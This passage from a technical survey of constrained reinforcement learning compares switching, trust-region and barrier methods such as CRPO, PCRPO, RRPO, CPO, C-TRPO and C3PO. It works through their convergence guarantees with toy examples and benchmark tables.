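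The proof follows the same idea as Polyak's, but it measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the best feasible policy π* and the current policy, averaged over the states that π* visits. The problem is not convex, so the proof instead uses the performance difference lemma, which expresses the gap between two policies' returns in terms of the advantages of their actions. For natural policy gradient steps, this lemma links that gap to the change in divergence.

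A cost step happens only when the estimated cost exceeds the limit by more than η. Since π* is within the limit, the step brings the current policy closer to π* by at least βη, apart from errors. A reward step brings it closer by β times the policy's shortfall in reward, again apart from errors. If the divergence starts at D₀, these reductions cannot add up to more than D₀ plus the total error E:

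β Σ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π_t)) + βη × (number of cost steps) ≤ D₀ + E.

The sum runs over the stored policies. Xu and colleagues choose a tolerance large enough that D₀ + E is at most βηT/2. If all T updates were cost steps, the left side would be βηT, which exceeds βηT/2. CRPO must therefore store at least one policy.

Suppose first that the stored policies have a positive total shortfall in reward. Then CRPO takes at most T/2 cost steps, so it stores at least T/2 policies. Dividing the inequality by βT/2 shows that their average shortfall is at most 2(D₀ + E)/(βT). If β is proportional to 1/√T, the total error E stays bounded and this bound is of order 1/√T.

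If the total shortfall is zero or negative, CRPO may have stored only a few policies, but on average they earn at least as much reward as π*. This is possible because they can exceed the limit by up to the tolerance, while π* must stay within it.

The toy run above fits neither description, because CRPO stores only 20 of 100 policies and their average reward is below the optimal 3.75. The run's step size is too large for its tolerance, so the condition on D₀ + E does not hold. For a tolerance of 0.02, the formula from Lan and Zhou satisfies the corresponding condition with 2.42 million updates and a step size of about 0.00004.

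With these settings, the robot reaches a speed of 0.52 after about 1,800 updates and stays there. About five cost steps follow each reward step, so CRPO stores only about 17 per cent of the policies. The case with few stored policies therefore applies, and nearly all the stored policies earn about 3.85, more than the best feasible reward. The run satisfies the theorem even though nearly all of the 2.42 million iterates exceed the limit by about 0.02.

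### The claimed advantage in convergence rate

Xu and colleagues also claim a theoretical advantage over the Lagrangian method. For policies with function approximation, such as neural networks, they compare their result with a 2020 analysis by Ding, Zhang and colleagues. Both analyses bound the reward gap at order 1/√T after T updates. Xu and colleagues report that the bound on constraint violation also falls as 1/√T for CRPO, but only as T^(−1/4) for the Lagrangian method. Ignoring constants and the error from limited network width, CRPO would need 100 updates to reach a violation of 0.1, and the Lagrangian method would need 10,000.

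However, both rates are upper bounds, so the method with the slower bound is not necessarily slower. The basic inequality for the Lagrangian method bounds its average excess by λ_T/(αT), where α is the step size of the multiplier. If the multiplier stays bounded and α is proportional to 1/√T, this bound falls as 1/√T, the same rate as CRPO's. The calculation assumes exact cost values, but it shows that T^(−1/4) is not an inherent limit of the Lagrangian method.

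Newer analyses of Lagrangian methods have also reversed the comparison of how many samples each approach needs. In Ni and Kamgarpour's comparison, CRPO needs more samples than the Lagrangian method C-NPG-PDA by a factor of ε⁻², and it also needs a simulator. The two results cover different classes of policy, so they do not prove that C-NPG-PDA would learn faster on a given task. Still, it is no longer true that CRPO has a better rate than Lagrangian methods in general.

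### Cartpole and Acrobot

The experiments in *CRPO* used two small simulated control tasks, each with two constraints. In Cartpole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 per time step, up to 200. One cost counts the steps the cart spends in any of five forbidden strips of the track. The other counts the steps on which the pole leans more than 6 degrees. An episode ends if the pole leans more than 12 degrees.

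In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link pendulum and earns a reward when its tip reaches a certain height. Each link has its own cost, which the agent incurs by applying torque in one direction while that link swings anticlockwise. Episodes last 500 steps.

Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with a Lagrangian method on Cartpole and Acrobot, using TRPO updates for both methods and averaging over ten random seeds. They set CRPO's tolerance to 0.5 on both tasks. The Lagrangian multiplier started at zero, and they chose its learning rate from several candidates for each task. The best rate was 0.005 on Cartpole and 0.0005 on Acrobot, a tenfold difference that supports their complaint about tuning.

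On both tasks, CRPO's costs fell below the limits sooner than the Lagrangian method's did, and then stayed very close to the limits. The Lagrangian method also ended with feasible policies, but its costs moved above and below the limits during training, and its return was lower than CRPO's. Unconstrained TRPO had the highest return but broke the limits.

These curves do not show safe exploration either. CRPO's costs started above the limits, so its early policies were infeasible. The later curves are averages over ten runs, so individual policies can be above or below the limit even when the average is close to it.

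Xu and colleagues also tested tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 on Acrobot, found almost identical learning curves, and concluded that the tolerance needs little tuning. This is a little surprising, because a tolerance of 10 lets the estimated cost exceed the limit by 10 before CRPO switches to cost steps. In 500-step episodes, a difference of that size may be hard to see on the curves. It would matter more with a limit of 25, as in many navigation benchmarks.

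Two small tasks and one baseline are weak evidence for a general advantage. The study did not compare CRPO with PID control of the multiplier, published a year earlier, or with the log-barrier method IPO. The experiments also do not test the theorems closely, because they used TRPO instead of natural policy gradient steps with the prescribed sizes, and their networks had two hidden layers of 128 units.

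Evidence from outside reinforcement learning is mixed. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) trained a network on Oklahoma census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, while limiting the difference in prediction loss between white and non-white people. Over ten runs, a switching method satisfied this constraint best among four constrained methods but reduced the overall loss least. The researchers thought two augmented Lagrangian methods, which add a squared penalty to the usual Lagrangian, offered the better compromise.

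The results also depended on the task and the settings. In a second test with five marital-status groups in Virginia, Kliachkin and colleagues found that the constrained methods performed comparably. *humancompatible.train* (2025) reports a smaller comparison by the same researchers on the Virginia data, with five one-minute runs per method. Both the switching method and the augmented Lagrangian method satisfied the constraints, but the latter reduced the loss faster with the chosen settings.

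## Switching with noisy cost estimates, conflicting gradients and uncertain dynamics

CRPO's cost estimate may be wrong, one update may undo the previous one, and the agent may later face dynamics that differ from those it trained on. Researchers have proposed a modified switching method for each problem.

### Noise near the threshold

With a tolerance of 0.02, the toy robot switches to cost steps when its estimated cost exceeds 0.52. The estimate is an average over a batch of episodes, with a normally distributed error. The last two columns give the chance of a wrong step when the error has a standard deviation of 0.05, and when four times as many episodes reduce this to 0.025:

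| True cost | Wrong step | Error of 0.05 | Error of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | cost | 8% | 0.3% |
| 0.51 | cost | 42% | 34% |
| 0.53 | reward | 42% | 34% |
| 0.55 | reward | 27% | 12% |
| 0.60 | reward | 5% | under 0.1% |

Larger batches prevent most mistakes far from the threshold but few of those close to it. Each mistake close to the threshold does little harm, but the mistakes do not cancel out, because a reward step raises the speed four or five times as much as a cost step lowers it. With very small steps and an error of 0.05, the robot's speed settles near 0.56 instead of 0.52, and only about 19 per cent of the estimates at that speed pass the test. Longer training does not remove the difference, and halving the error only lowers the speed to about 0.54.

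Upadhyay, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization*, prove bounds with the same pattern. In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. Only some clients report in each round, so the server's cost estimate contains two kinds of error, with total variance

V = σ_part²/m + σ_data²/(mB).

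Here m is the number of reporting clients and B is the number of examples each one evaluates. The first term comes from differences between clients, so evaluating more examples on each client does not reduce it. If each switch uses only the latest estimate, the bounds on the excess cost and on the loss in performance after K rounds are of order 1/√K + √V, and the √V term remains however long training lasts.

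Their remedy is to carry information over from earlier rounds. The momentum estimate is a running average,

Z_k = (1 − α)Z_{k−1} + αĈ_k,

where Ĉ_k is the fresh cost estimate and α is a weight between 0 and 1. If the true cost stays still, averaging multiplies the standard deviation of the error by √(α/(2 − α)). For α = 0.1, the error of 0.05 falls to about 0.011. The chance of a wrong reward step at a steady true cost of 0.55 drops from 27 per cent to under half a per cent, and the robot settles near 0.53.

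Momentum delays CRPO's otherwise immediate response to a rising cost. If the robot's cost rises by 0.01 per update, the running average with α = 0.1 trails the true cost by 0.09. The robot would therefore reach a speed of about 0.61 before the average passed 0.52 and triggered a cost step. Smaller policy steps reduce the delay but slow down training.

A second estimator, STORM, corrects for the movement. It evaluates the fresh data under both the current and the previous model, and uses the difference to update the old average:

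Z_k = (1 − α)(Z_{k−1} + Ĉ_k − Ĉ′_k) + αĈ_k,

where Ĉ′_k is the previous model's cost on the same data. Much of the noise is common to both evaluations and cancels in the difference. With batches of fixed size, Upadhyay and colleagues prove bounds of order K^(−1/4) for momentum and K^(−1/3) for STORM, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 takes 10,000 rounds with momentum and 1,000 with STORM.

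These bounds assume convex objectives and constraints. A further theorem allows some non-convex objectives but still requires a convex constraint, and the cost of a neural network policy is generally not convex. STORM also relies on data that do not depend on the model. In reinforcement learning, the policy determines which episodes occur, so finding the previous policy's cost on the same data would require reweighting the episodes or replaying them in a simulator. Momentum avoids this problem and could be added to CRPO with one line of code.

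Upadhyay and colleagues use one random group of clients to decide the type of step and draw a separate group to compute its gradient. If the same group did both, reward steps would come disproportionately from clients whose costs happened to be low, which would bias the gradient. An agent that uses one batch of episodes for both purposes has a similar bias, which separate batches would avoid.

One experiment trained a classifier on breast cancer data, minimising the loss on one class while keeping the loss on the other below 0.05. Six of 20 clients reported in each round, each using a single example to estimate the cost. Over 2,500 rounds and three runs, switching on the latest estimate failed to meet the constraint. Momentum and STORM met it about as fast as a version that used all the data, but their results varied more between runs. Both used α = 0.35, which roughly halves the noise, but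 they also used a larger step size than switching on the latest estimate (1.5 against 1.0), so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the estimator alone.

Noise had the opposite effect in a second experiment, making direct switching too cautious. A network trained on census data had to give two groups similar average predictions. The constraint was on the absolute difference between those averages, and noise makes a small absolute difference look larger on average, which presumably triggered unnecessary cost steps. Momentum and STORM came close to the results of the version with full information. Upadhyay and colleagues also tested constrained deep reinforcement learning and report that tracking the cost over time improved the trade-off between objective and constraint across their tasks. Their convergence theorems do not cover constrained deep reinforcement learning, so the evidence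 there is purely experimental.

### Steps that undo each other

Even with exact costs, CRPO's reward and cost steps can undo much of each other's progress. Suppose a policy has two parameters. The direction that raises reward fastest is g_r = (3, 0), and the direction that lowers cost fastest is g_c = (−1, 1). A reward step followed by a cost step of the same step size moves the policy along (2, 1). The cost step cancels a third of the reward step, yet the cost is higher than before both steps because (2, 1) points partly against g_c.

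*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the sharp switch with a band around the cost limit d. Its algorithm, PCRPO, takes a step to reduce cost if the cost is above d + h⁺ and a step to increase reward if it is below d + h⁻, where h⁺ is positive and h⁻ is negative. Between these thresholds, it combines the reward and cost gradients.

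How it combines them depends on the angle between them. If the angle is at most 90 degrees, the gradients do not conflict, and PCRPO follows their average. If it is larger, which shows up as a negative dot product g_r·g_c, each gradient first loses the part that opposes the other:

g_r⁺ = g_r − (g_r·g_c / |g_c|²) g_c

g_c⁺ = g_c − (g_r·g_c / |g_r|²) g_r.

PCRPO then follows the average of g_r⁺ and g_c⁺. In the example, the dot product of g_r and g_c is −3, and the projected gradients are (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 1), which average to (0.75, 1.25). The dot product of this average is 2.25 with g_r and 0.5 with g_c. Both are positive, so a short step in this direction raises reward and lowers cost. Projecting only g_c would give an average of (1.5, 0.5), and a step in that direction would still raise the cost.

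The method does not help when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because both projections are then zero. The gradients in the toy problem are always opposed in this way. With a band from 0.45 to 0.55 and the usual step size of 0.02, a robot that starts at rest speeds up to 0.488 and stays at that speed. One that starts at 0.9 slows to 0.54 and stays there, over the limit.

Larger policies can stop in the same way. If the limit restricts the best feasible policy, the two gradients must be exactly opposed there, since otherwise some small change would raise reward without raising cost. The same is true of the best policy for every other limit within the band, including looser ones. The convergence proof excludes this case, where the angle between the gradients is 180 degrees. It also uses a function whose gradient is g_r + g_c, which is equivalent to reward minus cost with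 equal weights. In the toy problem, maximising that function would give the robot a speed of 0.9. The proof therefore supports steady improvement in this combined score, but not convergence to the best feasible policy.

Shrinking the band during training at least partly solves the problem. Gu and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot with a cost limit of 40. With a fixed band from 20 to 60, the cost converged to the band's boundary. When the band gradually narrowed to nothing, the cost converged to the limit and the reward remained good.

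The band also has to suit the task. For four of their tasks, Gu and colleagues used these settings:

| Task | Cost limit | Band using both gradients |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyWalker | 40 | 35 to 45 |
| SafetyHumanoidStandup | 1,200 | 900 to 1,500 |
| SafetyAntVelocity | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| SafetyHopperVelocity | 25 | 16 to 25 |

PCRPO has no multiplier to tune, but its two band edges need some tuning instead. The upper edge is 50 per cent above the limit on one task and exactly at the limit on another.

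PCRPO achieved higher reward and lower cost than CRPO on the first two tasks. Training on these tasks left out the cost for the first 640,000 steps to encourage exploration, so the results concern only the later policies. On the hopper task, PCRPO achieved higher reward than a Lagrangian version of PPO and two projection methods, PCPO and CUP. It also kept its cost acceptable, which CUP and the Lagrangian method did not. On the ant task, PCRPO and PCPO both met the limit, but PCRPO had higher reward. In a separate SafetyHumanoidStandup test, projecting both gradients gave better reward and cost than projecting only one.

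### A limit that must hold for several possible environments

Cost estimates and gradients describe the training environment, but the dynamics can differ in deployment because a robot's motors wear out or a floor is more slippery than in the simulator. A robust CMDP therefore specifies a set of possible dynamics and scores each policy by its lowest expected reward and its lowest margin over that set. These two minima may occur under different dynamics.

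For an ordinary CMDP, the best return is a concave function of the limit, and the duality gap is zero. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* gives a two-state example in which this fails. One can picture a machine that is either running or cooling. Each step of running earns 1. While running, the machine can press a switch that starts one step of cooling, but the switch works only with some probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The policy is q, the chance of pressing the switch at each running step. With a discount factor of 0.5, the worst-case reward and the worst-case discounted cooling time are

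R(q) = 1/(0.5 + 0.1875q)

C(q) = 0.125q/(0.5 + 0.0625q).

The reward is lowest when the switch works 75 per cent of the time, and the cooling time is lowest when it works 25 per cent of the time.

The paper's numerical case requires a cooling time of 1 and reports a gap of 21/22. But even a machine that always presses the switch is sure of only 0.222, so no policy is feasible and 21/22 is not a duality gap. The example does work for smaller requirements. If the cooling time must be at least 0.1, the margin is C(q) − 0.1, and the multiplier with the lowest upper bound is about 2.455:

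| Chance of pressing, q | Worst-case reward | Worst-case cooling time | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 1.755 |
| 0.421 | 1.727 | 0.100 | 1.727 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The best feasible policy presses the switch 42.1 per cent of the time, but under the Lagrangian with a multiplier of 2.455 it ranks below both extremes. The duality gap is 1.755 − 1.727, or about 0.027. With a smaller multiplier, the top-ranked policy never cools, which breaks the constraint, and with a larger one it presses at every opportunity, which loses 0.27 of reward. In an ordinary CMDP, the best feasible policy at least ties for first under the correct multiplier.

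The concavity argument fails because reward and cooling time no longer depend on a single set of time shares. The best reward is 2 with no cooling requirement and 1.5 with a requirement of 0.2. If the best reward were concave in the requirement, it would be at least 1.75 at 0.1, but it is only 1.727.

Choosing a policy at random before each run closes the gap, and the paper discusses earlier work that proves strong duality for such random choices. If the machine uses q = 1 in 45 per cent of runs and q = 0 in the rest, its worst-case cooling time is 0.1 and its worst-case reward is 1.755. But it would never cool in 55 per cent of its runs, which may be unacceptable if overheating damages it.

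The gap also does not rule out every primal-dual algorithm, as the paper acknowledges. In this example, ordinary gradient updates drift away from q = 0.421 because the Lagrangian has a minimum there rather than a maximum. The proportional term of PID control would keep the policy there if its gain were above about 4.5.

A switching method is a simpler way to avoid the problem. It never maximises the Lagrangian, so it does not matter which policy would maximise it. A reward step lowers q and a constraint step raises it. With accurate worst-case estimates and small steps, q stays near the point where the cooling time equals the requirement minus the tolerance.

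The paper's algorithm, RRPO, applies CRPO's rule to worst-case estimates and stores the last accepted policy, whose reward becomes the target. A new policy replaces the stored one if it meets every constraint and the reward target, all within the tolerance. If it meets the constraints but its reward falls short, RRPO takes a reward step. If it violates a constraint, RRPO takes a step to reduce that violation. RRPO returns the stored policy instead of a random one. As printed, the algorithm takes no step after accepting a policy, so with exact estimates it would keep accepting the same one. The implementation presumably takes a reward step there as well.

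Uncertain dynamics remain difficult even for methods that avoid duality. RRPO's theorem bounds both the loss in reward and the constraint violation after T updates by terms of order 1/√T + c, where c is the largest total variation distance between the transition probabilities of any two possible dynamics. More training does not reduce c. An earlier version of the paper omitted this term, and a public review discussion exposed the error in the proof. In the cooling example, c is 0.5 and the worst-case rewards of all policies lie within 0.55 of each other, so the bound may not be useful there. The theorem also assumes that every policy visits every state with some minimum probability. A machine that starts out running and never presses the switch violates this assumption.

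In a grid experiment, the agent could take a short path past obstacles or a longer, safer one. Its moves were reliable in training but could slip in testing. RRPO learned the longer path, while CRPO learned the shorter one. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, RRPO incurred much less cost than CRPO when gravity rose from 0.0025 to 0.003. Both results show the value of planning for the worst case, but they don't show whether switching works better than duality, because CRPO had no worst-case estimates.

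A third experiment compared RRPO with a robust primal-dual method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a constraint on energy use. RRPO earned more reward within the constraint. A duality gap may explain the difference, but so may the primal-dual method's multiplier settings. In another comparison, the rewards from CRPO with worst-case estimates varied much more than RRPO's, partly because of CRPO's random draw.

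## C-TRPO and C3PO: a barrier built into the size of the policy step

CRPO and its variants choose each step based on the current policy's cost, so a step can take the policy over the limit. Trust region methods also predict the next policy's cost. The oldest of them, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), rules out steps with a predicted cost above the limit. C-TRPO adds a barrier that shortens steps towards the limit well before the policy reaches it, and C3PO is a version based on PPO that needs less computation.

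### CPO: predicting the cost of the next policy

Achiam and colleagues built CPO on TRPO. From the recorded episodes, CPO estimates the reward gradient g and the cost gradient b, and chooses the change in parameters Δ that solves

maximise g·Δ subject to J_C(π_k) + b·Δ ≤ d and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ κ.

Here H is the Fisher information matrix and κ is the cap on the divergence between successive policies. The solution follows the direction H⁻¹(g − νb), where ν acts as a Lagrange multiplier. CPO recalculates ν from scratch at every update, so ν cannot lag as the Lagrangian method's multiplier does. In the toy problem, with moves of at most 0.1, the robot's speed rises from 0 in steps of 0.1 until it reaches the limit of 0.5, then stays there.

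This works perfectly because the toy cost is a straight line. Suppose instead that the cost is x² and the limit is 0.25, so that 0.5 is still the highest speed allowed. At a speed of 0.4 the cost is 0.16 and its slope is 0.8, so the straight-line prediction permits a move of 0.1125. If the trust region also permits that move, the robot reaches 0.5125, with a cost of about 0.263. The next update brings it back to 0.5002, still slightly over the limit.

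With real policies, CPO's cost estimates have two more sources of error. CPO predicts the new policy's cost from the states that the old policy visited, although the new one may visit others. It also has only a noisy estimate of the current cost. Because CPO aims for the limit itself, any underestimate of the cost can put the next policy over the limit.

Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that subtracts an allowance for the worst-case prediction error. If the first policy is feasible and the estimates are exact, every later policy is feasible too, but the steps are tiny. With γ = 0.99, a margin of 1 and advantages bounded by 0.1, the update would cap the divergence at about 0.0000005, even if it left the predicted cost unchanged. A trust region with κ = 0.01 allows about 20,000 times as much. CPO uses the trust region, so its policies can violate the constraint.

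If no step inside the trust region meets the predicted limit, CPO takes the step that lowers cost fastest, regardless of reward. The experiments also added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. Constraining the sum almost entirely made up for CPO's approximation errors.

The experiments used the circle and apple-gathering tasks described for IPO, with a point robot, a four-legged "ant" and, on the circle task only, a humanoid. CPO brought the constrained cost almost directly to the limit, while a Lagrangian method with the same trust region often corrected too much or too little. On the ant's circle task, the Lagrangian method nearly met the limit until around iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost spiked. CPO is still a serious baseline. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of operations research problems, ranks it among the three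 methods with the most stable balance of reward and safety.

### A distance that grows near the limit

In CPO, the limit has no effect until a step could reach it. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (*Embedding Safety into RL*, 2025) argue that this makes CPO oscillate around the limit with large overshoots. Their algorithm, constrained trust region policy optimization (C-TRPO), changes how the trust region measures distance, so that a policy near the limit counts as far away and a policy over the limit counts as infinitely far away.

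The new distance uses a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function and one of its tangent lines. For a convex function φ and two positive numbers p and q, it is

B(p, q) = φ(p) − φ(q) − φ′(q)(p − q).

If a is the current policy's margin and a′ the new policy's, the ideal C-TRPO update maximises the estimated reward subject to

D_KL + β · B(a, a′) ≤ κ,

where D_KL is the usual divergence between the policies and β weights the barrier part. With φ(a) = −log a, the barrier part is

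B(a, a′) = a/a′ − 1 − log(a/a′),

which grows without bound as the new margin a′ goes to zero. No policy at or over the limit can satisfy the inequality, however large κ is.

For example, a toy robot with a speed of 0.4 has a margin of 0.1. Speeding up to 0.45 halves the margin, which gives 2 − 1 − log 2 = 0.307. Slowing down to 0.35 raises the margin to 0.15, which gives only 0.072, although the ordinary distance is 0.05 in both cases.

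An algorithm cannot calculate this exactly, because it does not know the cost of a policy it has not run. C-TRPO estimates the change in cost from the current policy's data, as CPO does. It also swaps the order, using B(a′, a). In their experiments, Milosevic and colleagues replaced the logarithmic φ with φ(a) = a log a, which performed better. These choices matter near the limit:

| New speed, starting from 0.4 | Ideal, −log a | Practical, −log a | Practical, a log a |
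|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.011 |
| 0.45 | 0.307 | 0.193 | 0.015 |
| 0.49 | 6.70 | 1.40 | 0.067 |
| 0.50 | infinite | infinite | 0.100 |
| above 0.50 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

With the function *a* log *a*, the distance to the limit used in practice is finite. The trust region may therefore include policies exactly at the limit, which leave no room for estimation error.

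### Shorter steps inside the limit, cost steps outside

C-TRPO then approximates the new distance by a quadratic function, as TRPO does with the ordinary one. The matrix H becomes

H + β φ″(a) b bᵀ,

where b is again the cost gradient. The extra term makes parameter changes expensive only if they change the cost. With H equal to the identity, β = 1, φ = −log a and a margin of 0.1, it multiplies the price of a move along b by 101 and leaves the price of other moves unchanged. Near the limit, the policy therefore moves mainly parallel to it. But a quadratic treats opposite moves alike, so moves away from the limit are just as expensive. A line search afterwards shortens any step whose practical distance exceeds κ.

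In the toy problem, we replace D_KL with ½(x′ − x)² and use the logarithmic barrier, with κ = 0.005 and β = 0.04. Without the line search, the robot's speed goes to 0.093, 0.183, 0.267, 0.343, 0.405, 0.448, 0.473, 0.486 and 0.493. Close to the limit, each step uses about half the remaining margin, much as in LB-SGD. But C-TRPO uses its estimate of the margin as it is, rather than a pessimistic estimate like LB-SGD's. If a robot at 0.49 overestimates its margin as 0.03, its next step takes it past the limit, to about 0.505.

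Once the estimated cost exceeds the limit, the margin is negative and the new distance is undefined. C-TRPO then switches to TRPO steps that only reduce cost, so it combines a barrier with a switching rule. It keeps taking these steps until the cost has fallen to a lower threshold, set at 80 per cent of the limit in the experiments (20 for a limit of 25). CRPO, by contrast, returns to reward steps as soon as the cost is within the tolerance. Without the gap between the limit and the lower threshold, which Milosevic and colleagues call hysteresis, a policy that had just recovered would have a tiny margin and could get stuck.

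Ignoring reward during recovery can leave the agent with a poor policy. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes a task with a cost limit of zero in which the agent must enter a second state to earn its reward, and one of the two actions there is harmful. The best policy enters and chooses the harmless action. If the initial policy doesn't always enter and sometimes chooses the harmful action, CPO never becomes more likely to enter, because entering raises the expected cost as long as the harmful action has some probability. If the initial policy enters half the time, the reward can never exceed half the optimum. C-TRPO uses the same kind of recovery step, and it would never take a reward step in this task because a limit of zero leaves no positive margin.

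### Does the new distance avoid barrier bias?

Milosevic and colleagues claim that, unlike a barrier in the objective, their distance does not change which policy is best. In the toy problem, IPO's barrier pushes against the reward and stops the robot at 0.415. C-TRPO's barrier only scales the reward gradient down. With very small steps and the logarithmic barrier, the robot's speed changes at the rate

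(10 − 10x) · a²/(a² + β).

This is positive at every speed below 0.5, so the robot slows its approach but never settles short of the limit.

The proof covers the constrained natural policy gradient (C-NPG), which rescales the reward gradient with the same matrix and follows it continuously rather than in discrete steps. Starting from any policy with a positive margin, C-NPG stays within the limits and converges to the best feasible reward. If several feasible policies achieve that reward, it converges to the one closest to its starting policy under the new distance. That policy has a positive margin on every constraint that does not have to be tight.

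The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy class that can represent every policy, such as the tabular softmax. A neural network trained on sampled episodes meets neither condition.

Even in theory, the bias disappears only in the limit of endless training. After time t, C-NPG has reached the policy that maximises

J_R(π) − D(π, π₀)/t,

where π₀ is the starting policy and D is the new distance. This is a barrier objective with weight 1/t, and the path of its optima as the weight shrinks is called the central path. Suppose the toy reward were simply 5x, the distance had only the logarithmic part with β = 1, and the robot started at rest. Its margin at time t would be 1/(2 + 5t), or 0.143 at t = 1, 0.019 at t = 10 and 0.002 at t = 100. A run that stops early therefore has a barrier bias too. The advantage over IPO with a fixed weight is that this bias keeps shrinking, without the hand-made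 schedule that CLARA uses.

The safety guarantees also become weaker in the implemented algorithm:

| Version | Guarantee on cost |
|---|---|
| Ideal update, with exact costs | Every policy is feasible if the first has a positive margin |
| C-NPG, followed continuously | The policy never leaves the feasible region |
| C-TRPO with estimated cost changes | The limit plus a worst-case error, no larger than CPO's |

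The error in the last row is smaller than CPO's because the barrier part takes up part of the divergence allowance κ. If it takes up half, the error falls by a factor of √2. In the earlier CPO example, where the limit is 25, the possible excess would fall from 140 to 99. This bound still assumes exact averages over the current policy's states, and Milosevic and colleagues did not analyse how many episodes C-TRPO needs.

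### C-TRPO on eight tasks

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium. Four reward running but penalise high speed, and four are navigation tasks. Each method trained for 10 million steps with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. The entries below give the final return, the final cost and the strong total of violations during training:

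| Task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 3107 / 25.1 / 1324 | 3002 / 20.8 / 2774 | 3099 / 18.8 / 244 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 2824 / 23.1 / 1142 | 2879 / 25.0 / 2547 | 2834 / 20.0 / 105 |
| HumanoidVelocity | 5570 / 16.2 / 117 | 5327 / 22.0 / 1110 | 5513 / 12.2 / 186 |
| HopperVelocity | 1696 / 25.7 / 3568 | 701 / 13.7 / 6076 | 1669 / 20.4 / 1056 |
| RacecarCircle | 29.8 / 23.1 / 2247 | 34.6 / 20.6 / 4890 | 30.3 / 21.7 / 1466 |
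| PointGoal | 20.4 / 28.2 / 2532 | 18.5 / 28.4 / 4095 | 20.9 / 29.6 / 2460 |
| PointPush | 0.7 / 28.9 / 2701 | 2.7 / 13.7 / 2828 | 0.9 / 27.1 / 2626 |
| CarButton | 1.1 / 33.5 / 6067 | 0.0 / 24.4 / 10343 | 1.0 / 36.8 / 6300 |

C-TRPO had lower total violations than the Lagrangian method on every task, usually with a similar return. Compared with CPO, it reduced total violations by 70 to 91 per cent on three of the running tasks and by about a third on RacecarCircle. On the other three navigation tasks, the two methods' total violations were within 4 per cent of each other, and C-TRPO's final cost was over the limit. C-TRPO was therefore safe at the end of training on average across tasks, but not on every task. It also had some violations during training on every task, so it did not achieve safe exploration on any of them.

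P3O, which adds a penalty for predicted violations to PPO's objective, had lower total violations than C-TRPO on six of the eight tasks. Milosevic and colleagues say that P3O gets less reward as a result. Its returns were clearly lower on RacecarCircle (0.9) and PointGoal (5.7), but about as high as C-TRPO's on the running tasks.

Both parts of C-TRPO contributed to its results. Adding hysteresis to CPO reduced violations, but C-TRPO without hysteresis still had fewer than CPO with it. On most tasks, returns fell only when β exceeded 1. When Milosevic and colleagues added noise to the cost value estimates on AntVelocity, total violations rose with the noise, as expected of a method that relies on an accurate margin.

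### C3PO: a limit on how much margin each update may use

According to *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), the drawback of CPO and C-TRPO is that inverting the Fisher matrix takes a lot of computation. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) replaces the update that requires this inversion with an extra term in PPO's loss. Its algorithm, C3PO, is meant for training in a simulator, where only the final policy has to be feasible.

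C3PO first separates the two parts of C-TRPO's distance and gives each its own limit. With the logarithmic barrier, the practical distance depends only on the ratio of the new margin to the old one. Limiting this distance therefore means that an update may use at most a fixed fraction w of the current margin. The experiments used w = 0.05, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.0013.

C3PO enforces this rule with a penalty. If A_C is the predicted increase in cost, a the current margin and L_PPO the usual PPO loss, training minimises

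L_PPO + ρ · max(0, A_C − min(a, wa)).

With a cost of 15 and a limit of 25, the margin is 10, so an update can raise the predicted cost by up to 0.5 without penalty. Each further unit of predicted cost adds ρ to the loss. If the cost is 30, the margin is −5, and the penalty applies until the predicted cost falls by 5. The loss is defined on both sides of the limit, so C3PO needs no recovery phase, and the reward still counts when the policy is over the limit. Setting w = 1 turns C3PO into P3O.

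The penalty enforces the rule exactly only if ρ is large enough. The slope of the reward in the toy problem is at most 10, so the value of 30 used in the experiments would be enough. With ρ = 3, the robot would settle at 0.7. The proof of exactness also assumes concave rewards and convex constraints, which a neural network does not provide. In addition, PPO takes only a limited number of gradient steps on the loss at each update.

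Milosevic and colleagues expect the slow approach to improve the final reward. They argue that a policy that reaches the limit early may get stuck at a poor local optimum there, while one that follows the central path approaches the limit near a better policy. C3PO only imitates this path, by limiting the use of the margin, and no theorem shows that its policies stay close to it.

### What C3PO achieved

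The C3PO experiments used the same eight tasks, limit, training length and number of seeds. These are final returns and costs:

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O | C-TRPO | C3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 3210 / 28.9 | 3122 / 21.2 | 3019 / 13.2 | 3043 / 15.0 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 3033 / 23.2 | 3020 / 27.0 | 2841 / 12.1 | 2458 / 13.3 |
| HumanoidVelocity | 5814 / 12.7 | 5492 / 4.2 | 5746 / 12.2 | 5389 / 1.2 |
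| HopperVelocity | 240 / 38.8 | 1633 / 14.6 | 1621 / 17.7 | 1674 / 9.9 |
| RacecarCircle | 30.9 / 31.7 | 0.9 / 13.1 | 29.5 / 20.2 | 25.9 / 5.0 |
| PointGoal | 9.4 / 22.5 | 5.7 / 17.1 | 19.3 / 23.3 | 23.8 / 37.9 |
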